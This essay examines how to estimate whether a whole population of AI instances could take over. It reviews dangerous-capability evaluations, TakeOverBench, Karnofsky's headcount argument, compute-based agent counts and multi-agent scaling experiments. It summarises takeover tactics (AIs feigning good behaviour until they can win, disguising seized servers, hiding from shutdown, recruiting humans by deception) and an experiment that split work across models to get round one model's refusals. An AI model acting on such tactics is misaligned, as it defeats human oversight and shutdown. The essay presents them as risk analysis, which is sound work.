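# Measuring the Takeover Capability of a Whole AI Population

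## What takeover capability means for many AI instances

The takeover capability of an AI population is how far a collection of running AI systems could get toward permanent control of the human future if all of them tried. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI have mostly asked a narrower question, what one model can do. But companies run many copies of a model at once. A trained model is a file of numbers that is easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of running copies. Each running copy, with its own task, memory and tools, is called an instance.

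An instance that takes actions is an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes an instance an agent: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, the outcome goes back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. An AI population is all the instances under consideration, such as every copy of one model inside one company, or every copy of every model in the world. We can learn little about the second population from an estimate for the first.

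Takeover means that AI systems gain control over the human future that people cannot take back, whether or not anyone is killed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a related idea, permanent human disempowerment, as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course and of every realistic way to restore it. They note that people might still live in material comfort. The more common official term is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Takeover covers only the impossible cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response framework on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery. This is reasonable because an emergency plan is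 much more useful when recovery is possible.

Propensity is how likely the instances are to attempt a takeover, and to attempt it together. It is separate from capability. A bank's staff could probably empty the vault tonight if they acted together, but that doesn't mean they are likely to do it. Joint capability is whatever a group of instances can do that no member can do alone.

### Testing one model at a time

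A single-model evaluation tests one model, usually running as one agent or a small team, for a dangerous ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave this kind of testing much of its vocabulary. It separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do, and lists nine dangerous capabilities for the first kind. Five are ways to exert force or influence: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and weapons acquisition. Another is long-horizon planning, which means carrying out many dependent steps over a long period and adapting when something goes wrong. AI development means building new AI systems or improving existing ones. A model with situational awareness can tell a test from real use. Self-proliferation means breaking out of the local environment, earning money, renting computers and running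 many other AI systems on them.

To test for an ability, an evaluator sets a task that stands in for it, tries to draw out the model's best performance, and scores the result. In "Make-me-say", a game from Google DeepMind, the model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. Before the release of GPT-4 and Claude, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center tested both models for self-proliferation. Scores like these inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether to release the model, and how tightly to guard it. Shevlane and colleagues add a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims are bad. This rule already considers capability separately from propensity, but only for a single model.

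They touched on groups of AIs, writing that a model might borrow a missing ability from another AI system and that testers should check whether other AIs can draw it into collusion against human interests. But their unit of measurement was still the individual model, and that has largely remained the practice. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests of leading models that went beyond individual systems, and *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) still describes safety evaluations as typically assessing models one at a time.

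TakeOverBench is a good place to see the consequences. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and the Existential Risk Observatory launched the site in January 2026 to track progress toward an AI takeover. TakeOverBench's makers started from the nine capabilities, searched dozens of public benchmarks for suitable measures, and tied the capabilities to four takeover scenarios. In three of these, AI uses weapons of mass destruction, persuades and manipulates people, or improves itself beyond human control. In the fourth, AIs in powerful positions collude. (Deception fell out along the way. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page has separate entries for chemical and biological weapons and none for deception.)

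The collusion scenario rests on three capabilities, and the site scores each from a benchmark that one model takes alone:

| Capability | Benchmark | Best score, April 2026 | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | METR Horizon Benchmark | 12% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 100% stands for tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, done with 50% success |
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Share of questions answered correctly |
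| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% (GPT-5) | 100% is the best forecaster in the dataset, 0% the worst |

These scores belong to models from 2025, and the scales are less rigorous than they look. The planning score equals just under five hours of expert work. When TakeOverBench launched, 100 percent meant eight hours, and on that scale the same model would have scored about 60. The site's makers raised the 100 percent mark to forty hours after Thomas Kwa of METR, the organisation behind the benchmark, objected that eight hours was too little autonomy for a takeover. On the site's *Political strategy* page, they concede that forecasting questions do not measure political strategy directly and were the best option they could find.

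A larger gap is that the scenario consists of instances working together, but no part of the table involves two instances doing so. The scenario's page, *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, says only that such a takeover becomes possible once AIs have the listed abilities. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026) says that a score of 100 percent would not mean a takeover, because nobody knows where the threshold lies. The table is defensible as a list of necessary conditions, since instances that cannot plan will not keep a conspiracy going. But the score would be the same for ten instances answering customer emails as for ten million running a power grid, because it does not account for the number of instances or what they control.

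### Six quantities

An estimate for a whole population needs at least the following.

| Quantity | What the estimator has to find out |
|---|---|
| Number of instances | How many run at once, or soon could |
| Ability of each | What one instance can do alone |
| Gain from working together | How much more the group achieves than its members would separately |
| Access | Which systems, machines, accounts and money the instances can reach |
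| Propensity to act together | How likely instances are to try, and to join the same attempt |
| Human defences | How fast and how well people can detect, stop and undo an attempt |

Single-model evaluations cover the second row and a little of the fifth. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a comparable breakdown for a single autonomous system: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, and weak safeguards. Their breakdown leaves out the number of instances and the gain from working together, and a population estimate depends crucially on both. They also warn against multiplying such factors into one universal score, which applies to populations too. AIs with modest ability and free access to a payments network may achieve more than highly capable AIs with no access.

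Access deserves its own row because it can change while the model stays the same. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, separate a system's capabilities and propensities from its deployment setting, the resources it can reach, and its permissions. They argue that researchers still understand capabilities and propensities too poorly to base policy on them, so they advise policymakers to work on the other three now.

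The table supports two questions that people often run together. What could the population do if every instance cooperated? And what is it likely to do? Suppose there are N instances and k of them join an attempt. Leaving aside which ones join, the chance of a takeover is the sum, over every possible k, of

P(k instances join) × P(success, given that k join).

Takeover capability is one part of this sum, the chance of success if all N instances join. Estimating the likely outcome also requires the other parts. Suppose a population would have a 50 percent chance of success if all N joined, and the chance of all N joining is 1 in 1,000. The risk from all N joining is then 0.05 percent, and smaller coalitions add further risk.

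There is a decent argument for studying capability anyway. Propensity is very hard to measure because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, a problem that Shevlane and colleagues raised in 2023. If a population would fail to take over even with full cooperation, an error about its propensity does no harm. But full cooperation is an extreme assumption, and once populations are large and capable enough, the estimate may be that all of them could succeed. It would then no longer help anyone decide which population to worry about, and evaluators would have to consider propensity again.

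### A thousand copies

Numbers matter less simply than they seem to. Take a break-in that one instance has a 1 percent chance of completing, and let a thousand instances try. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%.

A single-model evaluation would report a 1 percent success rate, and a reader might well take comfort from it.

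If the thousand are instead copies of one model, and all of them fail at the same step whenever any of them does, then the 1 percent is the chance that their shared method works. The other 999 attempts add nothing, so the chance of at least one success is still 1 percent. The average number of successes per trial is ten in both cases. With independent attempts, most trials produce fairly close to ten successes, while with identical copies, 99 trials in 100 produce none and the remaining one produces a thousand.

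Real copies fall somewhere between fully independent and perfectly correlated. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, and different tasks and tools also make copies behave differently, but the copies share training and therefore blind spots. If the thousand behaved like fifty clusters of twenty, with each cluster succeeding or failing together, the chance of at least one success would be about 40 percent. An estimator therefore needs the number of effectively independent attempts, which nobody can determine from a count of running instances.

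Hammond and colleagues warn that agents with the same training may fail together, but may also find it easier to collude. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues similarly argue that copies of one base model should have fewer conflicting aims within the group. A uniform population may therefore get fewer distinct attempts at takeover but be more likely to make an attempt together.

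Defenders can also lower the chance that at least one instance succeeds. Suppose many instances make independent attempts one after another, each with about a 1 percent chance of success, and each failure carries a 1 percent chance that someone notices and shuts every instance down. The chance of a success before the shutdown is then about 50 percent. Without the defenders, the same number of equally capable instances would be nearly certain to succeed at least once.

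### What a group can do that its members cannot

This arithmetic assumes that a single instance has some chance of success. For many tasks it has none, so repeated attempts do not help. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no agent in a group could produce alone, but that the group can produce together. One agent coordinates. A second, which can search the web, collects market news and company filings. A third, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. A fourth, which can run code, analyses the trends, and the coordinator writes up the result.

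One fair objection is that the group's advantage comes from how people divided the permissions, and would disappear if they gave all four tools to one agent. The objection is weaker when an agent lacks something harder to supply than a tool. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards had been removed. The researchers split the task of producing vulnerable code so that Claude got the difficult, innocent-looking parts and Llama got the parts Claude would refuse. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. Separate safety tests of the two models would have missed this. Because people chose the division of labour, the experiment is evidence about joint capability but provides almost no evidence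 about whether models would arrange such a thing themselves.

Tomašev and colleagues extend the idea to general intelligence. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that an AI able to do any task people routinely do might first appear as a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. They expect economic incentives to favour such networks because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs. They also think AI groups have advantages over human organisations because members can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of managers.

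Part of the paper's argument is out of date. It relies on individual agents being weak and puts most models' limit on software tasks below three hours, but TakeOverBench's planning score already implies a limit of nearly five hours. The more one agent can do by itself, the less a group gains from pooling different skills. Groups would still gain from numbers, speed and combining their access, so populations are still worth studying, but stronger individuals change which gains matter most.

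Hammond and colleagues go further and describe what they call emergent agency. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, which is an emergent capability. Describing the colony as aiming to build the mound also helps predict what it will do, though it would be strange to say this of any one termite. They count this as an emergent goal. Their AI example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot has instructions to raise engagement or filter unwanted posts, but together they steadily shift users' political views. If groups can have goals in this sense, checking the intentions of each instance could miss the goal of the group.

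A February 2025 report describes its section on emergent agency as "necessarily quite speculative". The section is the only one without a case study, and the report identifies no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists a more recent incident, the attack on Hugging Face, which involved 1,200 agents. However, an estimate of takeover capability doesn't need to establish emergent agency. Joint capability is enough, and the evidence for it is better. If the model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) is correct, safety in a small population does not guarantee safety in a large one, so testing a handful of agents cannot settle whether a large population is safe.

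Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may also be easier to govern than one very capable system, because messages and payments between agents can pass through channels that overseers record and restrict, whereas the reasoning inside a single model is opaque. This advantage holds only for agents that stay inside those channels.

### Pinning down "takeover"

It is hard to tell when a population has reached the threshold. For general intelligence, Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks beyond any single member, across a wide enough range of subjects, and they accept that there may be no clear moment of arrival. Takeover capability is even harder to judge. In a footnote to a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra considers using the statement that AI systems could take over the world if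 they worked together as a forecasting target. She finds it too confusing, partly because it is unclear what counts as takeover, and prefers to forecast a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep running and multiplying if every human died.

Two forecasters could agree on every fact about the instances and still give very different probabilities of takeover, because one counts certain cases as takeovers and the other does not. In one such case, AI systems run most of the economy, and a parliament keeps a legal power to switch them off but could never use it without doing too much harm. In another, a population of AI instances seizes a country's power grid and loses it again after a month. In a third, a small group of people takes power with the help of AI systems and later finds that it cannot dismiss them.

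Cotra's substitute is clearer, but it addresses a different question. She notes that AI systems might take over before they are self-sufficient, while they still depend on people for physical work. Keeping the original question requires a more precise definition, which must specify the population, the date, the access the instances start with, what they must control, and for how long. It must also specify how people respond, since a population that could beat an unsuspecting world might lose if people had a week's warning. Finally, "cannot take back" needs a limit on time or cost, because without one people will again disagree about whether recovery is impossible or only costly.

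Such a definition might read: "On 1 January 2028, all running instances of the listed models, acting together and starting with the access they already have, could reach a position that fully informed governments and companies could not reverse within five years." The five-year limit is arbitrary and will draw objections. But forecasters who disagree about whether the statement is true have a factual disagreement, which they can trace to one of the six quantities. Nobody can safely run the full test, so researchers have to estimate the quantities separately. The number of instances is the easiest place to start.

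## Karnofsky's headcount argument and later counts of AI instances

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known headcount argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He defines "defeat" as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside whether AI systems would try to do this, so his argument concerns takeover capability, not propensity.

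Earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had mostly worried about AI far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky takes that worry seriously but thinks the danger remains without it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone builds an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Training the system takes vastly more computing than running one copy, so its developer can run an enormous number of copies straight away.
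3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Their number reaches billions.
4. The copies coordinate against people.
5. A population with human skills, and with numbers and resources to rival humanity's, could defeat humanity.

To make the last step intuitive, Karnofsky asks us to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would worry about them, so we should worry about AIs without bodies too.

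### The arithmetic

Karnofsky takes his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing it would take to train and run an AI able to transform the economy. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. He assumes 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP per second for running one copy, so the computing used for training could instead run copies for

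10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million years of work, or several hundred million copies running for about a year each. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so 300 million copies would equal 6 percent of that population. Karnofsky gives a range of 5–10 percent. That many copies would also be over a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

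The division gives years of work, and to turn that into a headcount we also have to assume how long the model took to train. If training took a year, the developer's hardware can run about 300 million copies at once. If training took three months, the hardware is four times as fast and can run more than a billion.

Even so, 6 percent of the workforce falls short of Karnofsky's own standard of a population in the same range as humanity's or larger. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third step. Growth through new hardware would be fairly slow, because people have to make the chips and build the data centres, but growth through efficiency could be much faster. In *Economic impact of AI*, a collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that rate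 continued and came entirely from models needing less computing, the chips that run 300 million copies would be able to run nearly 4 billion within a year.

### The premises in 2026

Four of Karnofsky's premises were forecasts: the date (around 2036), the training compute, the running cost, and the arrival of a system that can do any remote job.

Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run an AI has held up well. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce one token, the word or word fragment in which language models read and write. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Multiplying the two and dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second for work at a human pace. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 falls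 towards the top of that range.

Training compute is still far below the 10^30 FLOP that Karnofsky assumed. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and extrapolation suggested about 30 such models by the start of 2027. For a model trained on 10^26 FLOP that takes as much compute to run as GPT-5, dividing training compute by the compute needed to run one copy for a year, as Karnofsky did, gives between about 20,000 and 1.1 million copies.

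A system that can do any remote job does not exist yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that it had tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. But the date may prove too late. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that another year or two of progress at the same pace would probably bring what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

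An early arrival would make the first population smaller. Karnofsky notes that a later date would raise his count, because developers would have more computing by then, and the same reasoning works in reverse. If 10^28 FLOP turned out to be enough for human-level AI, and each copy still cost 10^14 FLOP per second, the division would give about 3 million copies. This is close to what Amodei expects. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. (The essay also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but that is a thought experiment and not a count.)

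### What existing chips can run

A single training run is no longer a good guide to how many copies a company can run. Epoch AI estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI's hardware for running models could do about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough to match Grok-3's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in ten days. It makes more sense to estimate how many workers this hardware could support.

By Epoch AI's estimate, the hardware produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of workers this amounts to depends on what we count as one worker:

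| What counts as one worker | Needed per worker | Workers on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated computing of a human brain | 10^15 FLOP per second | About 100,000 |
| One copy at Karnofsky's running cost | 10^14 FLOP per second | About 1.2 million |
| Eight hours of human software work, done by GPT-5 | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Eight hours of human thought, put into words | 240,000 tokens a day | About 80 million |

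The second row applies Karnofsky's figure to Epoch's hardware estimate, and the other rows are Epoch's own. The first two rows count copies running around the clock, while the last two assume eight-hour working days. Epoch combined the two token-based methods into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The third row is the most relevant to takeover capability because it starts from finished work, though it covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

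These figures go out of date quickly. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity to run agents grew at the same rate as the world's, the October 2025 figure of 7 million would have risen to about 32 million a year later.

The most recent count, by Li and Bye (2026) in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, covers the whole world. They start with projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips. They calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips or equivalents that memory could supply, then multiply by the number of agents one chip can run at once. For today's most capable models, they estimate 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time. An agent that never stops works 168 hours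 a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so these agents would supply the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

This is an upper limit for the end of 2027, and nobody has counted that many agents at work. It assumes that every chip runs agents, but companies also need chips for training and experiments, and Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay some of the hardware. Karnofsky's 300 million copies run without stopping, so the comparable figure is at most 171 million agents, a little over half as many. If capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would reach 300 million by about mid-2029, even from the low end of the range. There may therefore be enough computing capacity for Karnofsky's population before anyone has built the human-level system his argument assumes.

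### Why the counts differ so much

Model size makes the largest difference to the count. A model with more active parameters, the internal numbers it uses to produce each token, needs more computing per token. When Li and Bye repeat their calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computing to run, the same chips support about 1.9 billion agents, at least 11 times as many as before. That is enough to meet Karnofsky's test of rivalling humanity in number, but these agents are less capable than the best available. Anyone estimating the number of agents has to choose a model first, and the largest count will usually come from a weaker model.

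A company can run fewer AI copies at higher speed or more copies at lower speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. In total thought, that equals 50 million copies at human speed. But the million fast copies could finish a long chain of dependent steps before defenders had met to discuss the first one, while the 50 million slower copies could watch more places and talk to more people at once. Amodei notes that fast copies may still have to wait for the physical world or for slow software.

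The number of tokens per task matters just as much. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, and that range alone changes the count tenfold. Models that reason at length before acting may succeed more often, but fewer of them can run at once on the same hardware.

Some counts are much lower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates only 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in early 2026, about the same as Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone a few months before. The definition of a worker does not explain the gap, because at the post's rate of about 58 million tokens per worker per month, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would alone support nearly 10 million workers. One of the post's three methods starts from the revenue of AI providers, which leaves out free use and idle capacity. That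 makes sense for measuring a labour market, but a takeover attempt could also use chips that no one was paying for.

### Objections

Karnofsky argues that if AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with those of humans. He accepts that AIs belonging to many different companies and governments might keep one another in check, and that this is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI, but he thinks it fails under these conditions. He is right about takeover capability almost by definition, since the term assumes that every instance joins in. As an argument about the likely outcome, though, his reply assumes that AIs would be willing to coordinate, which is the point in dispute. His only remark on how separate AIs would coordinate is a footnote suggesting that they could open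 email accounts and write to each other, which doesn't explain why they would.

The number of AIs in a takeover attempt could depend heavily on how many companies' models join it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. If one company's models attempted a takeover while everyone else's kept working for people, the other AIs would probably outnumber the attackers.

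A second objection is that access matters more than headcount. Karnofsky would agree up to a point, since he always speaks of numbers and resources together. He expects people to grant AIs access because it benefits them, until AIs help make high-level decisions at companies and operate cars, robots and military drones. AIs without such access could earn money by trading, or recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. Amodei makes a similar point about AIs' lack of bodies, noting that people already do plenty of work for someone they have never met.

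These replies are persuasive against the idea that software cannot affect the physical world. They do not show how much access a population of a given size would get, which has to be measured separately. The comparison with another planet also overstates the AIs' independence, because people on another planet would have their own land and power supply, while AI instances run in buildings that humans own and guard.

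The most obvious defence is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky concedes that this would make a takeover harder, but it doesn't reassure him much. He expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, much as rebels avoid hopeless battles, so warning signs might come too late to help. Meanwhile, the AIs would look for a headquarters safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent property and servers for them, or they could take over a company's servers and make it look as if those servers were still doing ordinary work. He also says a huge population could fit into a relatively small space, perhaps underground.

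The last claim fits badly with the arithmetic. Epoch's 7 million workers ran on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 15 workers per chip, so a secret site with a thousand chips could run about 15,000. They could do serious damage, but the headcount argument is about hundreds of millions. At the computing per copy that Karnofsky assumes, 300 million copies would need roughly 260 times the computing OpenAI had for running models in autumn 2025. Nobody could hide that much hardware underground, so most of the population would have to stay in large, known data centres, where people can shut them down. Better efficiency would weaken this point over time, and faked work could delay the decision to shut them down. The strongest form of Karnofsky's reply is therefore that people would not notice in time, or would depend on the AIs too much to turn them off.

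Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs few human-level AIs. The unused computing power would then be dangerous, because a single escaped AI could hack or rent servers and copy itself. For now, there is little spare computing power. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. An escaped AI would therefore have to outbid paying customers or take computing power that somebody would miss.

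Karnofsky does not answer the problem of shared blind spots. He compares 300 million copies to workforces and armies as if each copy were a different person. Shared blind spots matter less once any copy finds a working method, since the rest can then use it. Developers might also make the copies more varied, and Amodei imagines groups of copies trained for different specialities.

Even varied copies have to divide up the work. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that millions of automated AI researchers might make limited progress if they could not split up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. Karnofsky assumes that each new copy adds a full worker's output, however many are already running. If output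 grows much more slowly than headcount, 300 million copies might achieve only what a few million well-organised people could. Researchers can find out how output grows with headcount only by running groups of different sizes on the same task.

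## Experiments that measure what adding agents gains

The largest experiment to vary the number of agents is Microsoft Research's *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which had groups of up to 1,024 agents rebuild existing software from scratch. Scores rose with group size all the way up to the largest group, though each doubling added only a few percentage points. When other researchers gave groups and single agents the same total computing power, the groups often did worse than the single agents.

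### Rebuilding software with up to 1,024 agents

The tasks come from ProgramBench, a set of 200 software-reproduction problems. The agents receive a finished program they can run but whose code they cannot read. They have six hours, without internet access, to write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests check how often it does. Zhan and colleagues chose the five tasks on which leading models score worst. The original programs include FFmpeg (which processes video and audio), the interpreter for the PHP programming language, and pandoc (which converts documents between formats). They range from about 100,000 to 2.8 million lines of code.

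Every agent was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, and no agent managed the others. All got the same instructions apart from an ID. Each agent read what the others had done, announced which part it would take, wrote that part, compared the part's behaviour with the original's, and merged it into the group's shared code. Then it picked another part. Agents settled clashes by direct message and posted short findings on a shared board. The instructions ranked posts about disproved ideas as the most valuable, because they stop other agents from spending time on those ideas.

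Averaged over the five programs, one agent passed 19.3 percent of the tests, 8 agents passed 20.7 percent, 32 passed 26.5 percent and 128 passed 28.8 percent. Zhan and colleagues ran 1,024 agents on pandoc only:

| Agents | Total running time | Pandoc tests passed | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 agent-hours | 33.9% | |
| 128 | About 700 agent-hours | 50.9% | 2.4 points |
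| 1,024 | About 4,800 agent-hours | 55.1% | 1.4 points |

The running times follow from the launch schedule, which started one agent every 30 seconds for the first hour and every 3 seconds after that. They are a rough stand-in for cost, because Zhan and colleagues report neither tokens nor dollars. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents took about seven times as much running time and raised the pass rate by 4 points.

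*Ecology of AI Agents* describes these pass rates as rising with the logarithm of the number of agents, which would mean that every doubling adds the same number of points. The results fit that pattern only loosely. On the five-program average, each doubling added about half a point between 1 and 8 agents, 2.9 points between 8 and 32, and 1.1 points between 32 and 128. Zhan and colleagues give no margins of error, so we cannot tell whether these differences are real or noise.

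Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, the 128-agent group had passed 30 percent of the tests by the half-hour check, when only about 60 of its agents had started. The group of 32 reached that level by the one-hour check and the group of 8 by an hour and a half, while the single agent was still below it after two hours. Speed matters for takeover capability because a faster attempt leaves people less time to notice and respond.

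The agents' records contain examples of them organising themselves. In a group of 32, several agents had approved a piece of PHP code when another found a case that broke it. They withdrew their approval, then reviewed the code again after its author fixed the fault. In the 128-agent groups, agents chose reviewers for their past experience and returned to the same ones. With 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging other agents' code, and an agent with finished work could contact a few of them and hand it to whichever answered first. Such a group does not depend on any one member, so defenders could not stop it by finding and removing a leader. However, these episodes were selected, and Zhan and colleagues do not measure how common they were or how much they added to the score.

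### When a group does worse than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small groups across 260 combinations of model, task set and type of group, keeping the instructions, tools and total computing the same. In independent groups, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. Centralised groups had a coordinator, decentralised groups debated as equals, and hybrid groups combined the two. The table gives the change in success rate relative to one agent.

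| Task set | One agent's success rate | Best type of group | Worst type of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | −39% | −70% |

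Averaged over everything, groups did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

Adding agents improved results on financial questions because the work divides well. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third works out the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combines the findings. Crafting tasks can't be usefully divided in this way. A single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in the grid and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary.

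Coordination overhead is the extra effort that agents put into directing and informing one another. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, while centralised groups took 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3. Single agents and groups had the same average budget of 4,800 tokens, or about 1,200 per agent in a group of four, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task itself.

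Groups also repeated work. Kim and colleagues estimate that more than one agent did the same subtask 41 to 50 percent of the time. Elsewhere the paper defines this number as the similarity of the agents' outputs, so it is best treated as a rough indicator. The announcements and failure notes in Agensh are meant to prevent this repetition.

Mistakes can also spread when one agent builds on another's error or when nobody checks the combined answer. Kim and colleagues estimate from the execution records that independent groups amplified errors 17-fold and centralised groups, whose coordinator checks the work, about 4-fold. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, but the groups' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

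The best-supported finding is that adding agents helps little when a single agent is already strong. Kim and colleagues found that more agents usually made results worse once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45 percent. This rule was right in 15 of 16 checks on the software and command-line tasks. But on the office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63 percent of the time, decentralised groups still improved on it by 6 percent. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

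*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports a clear case of this ceiling with larger groups. On simple tasks, 64 copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.964 for quality and 256 copies scored 0.967, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 45 percent of the 256 agents chose to do nothing. The score for 64 copies left almost no room for improvement, so the result provides little evidence about what adding agents gains on hard tasks.

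Agensh fits the 45 percent rule, since its single agent passed 34 percent of the tests on pandoc and 19 percent on average. The rule offers little reassurance about takeover. If one agent could already do a step of a takeover reliably, the danger from that step would not depend on the group. Group size matters for the steps where one agent usually fails, and groups have the most to gain on such tasks.

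### More agents or more computing?

In six hours, 128 agents use far more computing than one agent does. We therefore cannot tell from Agensh alone whether its gains came from having more agents or simply from more computing. To separate the two, let S(n, c) be the average score of n agents that share a total amount of computing c. Suppose one agent uses c before the deadline, and n agents use n times as much. The total gain is then

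S(n, nc) − S(1, c) = [S(1, nc) − S(1, c)] + [S(n, nc) − S(1, nc)].

The part with a single agent in both terms is the gain from computing, which is how much one agent would improve if it had the whole group's computing to itself. The rest is the gain from splitting that computing among n agents. Zhan and colleagues measured the total gain. Kim and colleagues measured the gain from splitting for small groups on small budgets and found that it was often negative.

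Measuring the gain from splitting for 128 agents on pandoc would require running a single agent for about 700 hours, or 29 days, because a model produces its tokens one after another. Zhan and colleagues did not do this, and there is some reason to think the agent would waste much of that time. They note that a single agent rarely keeps going for even six hours, and they had to add an automatic prompt telling it to look for more work.

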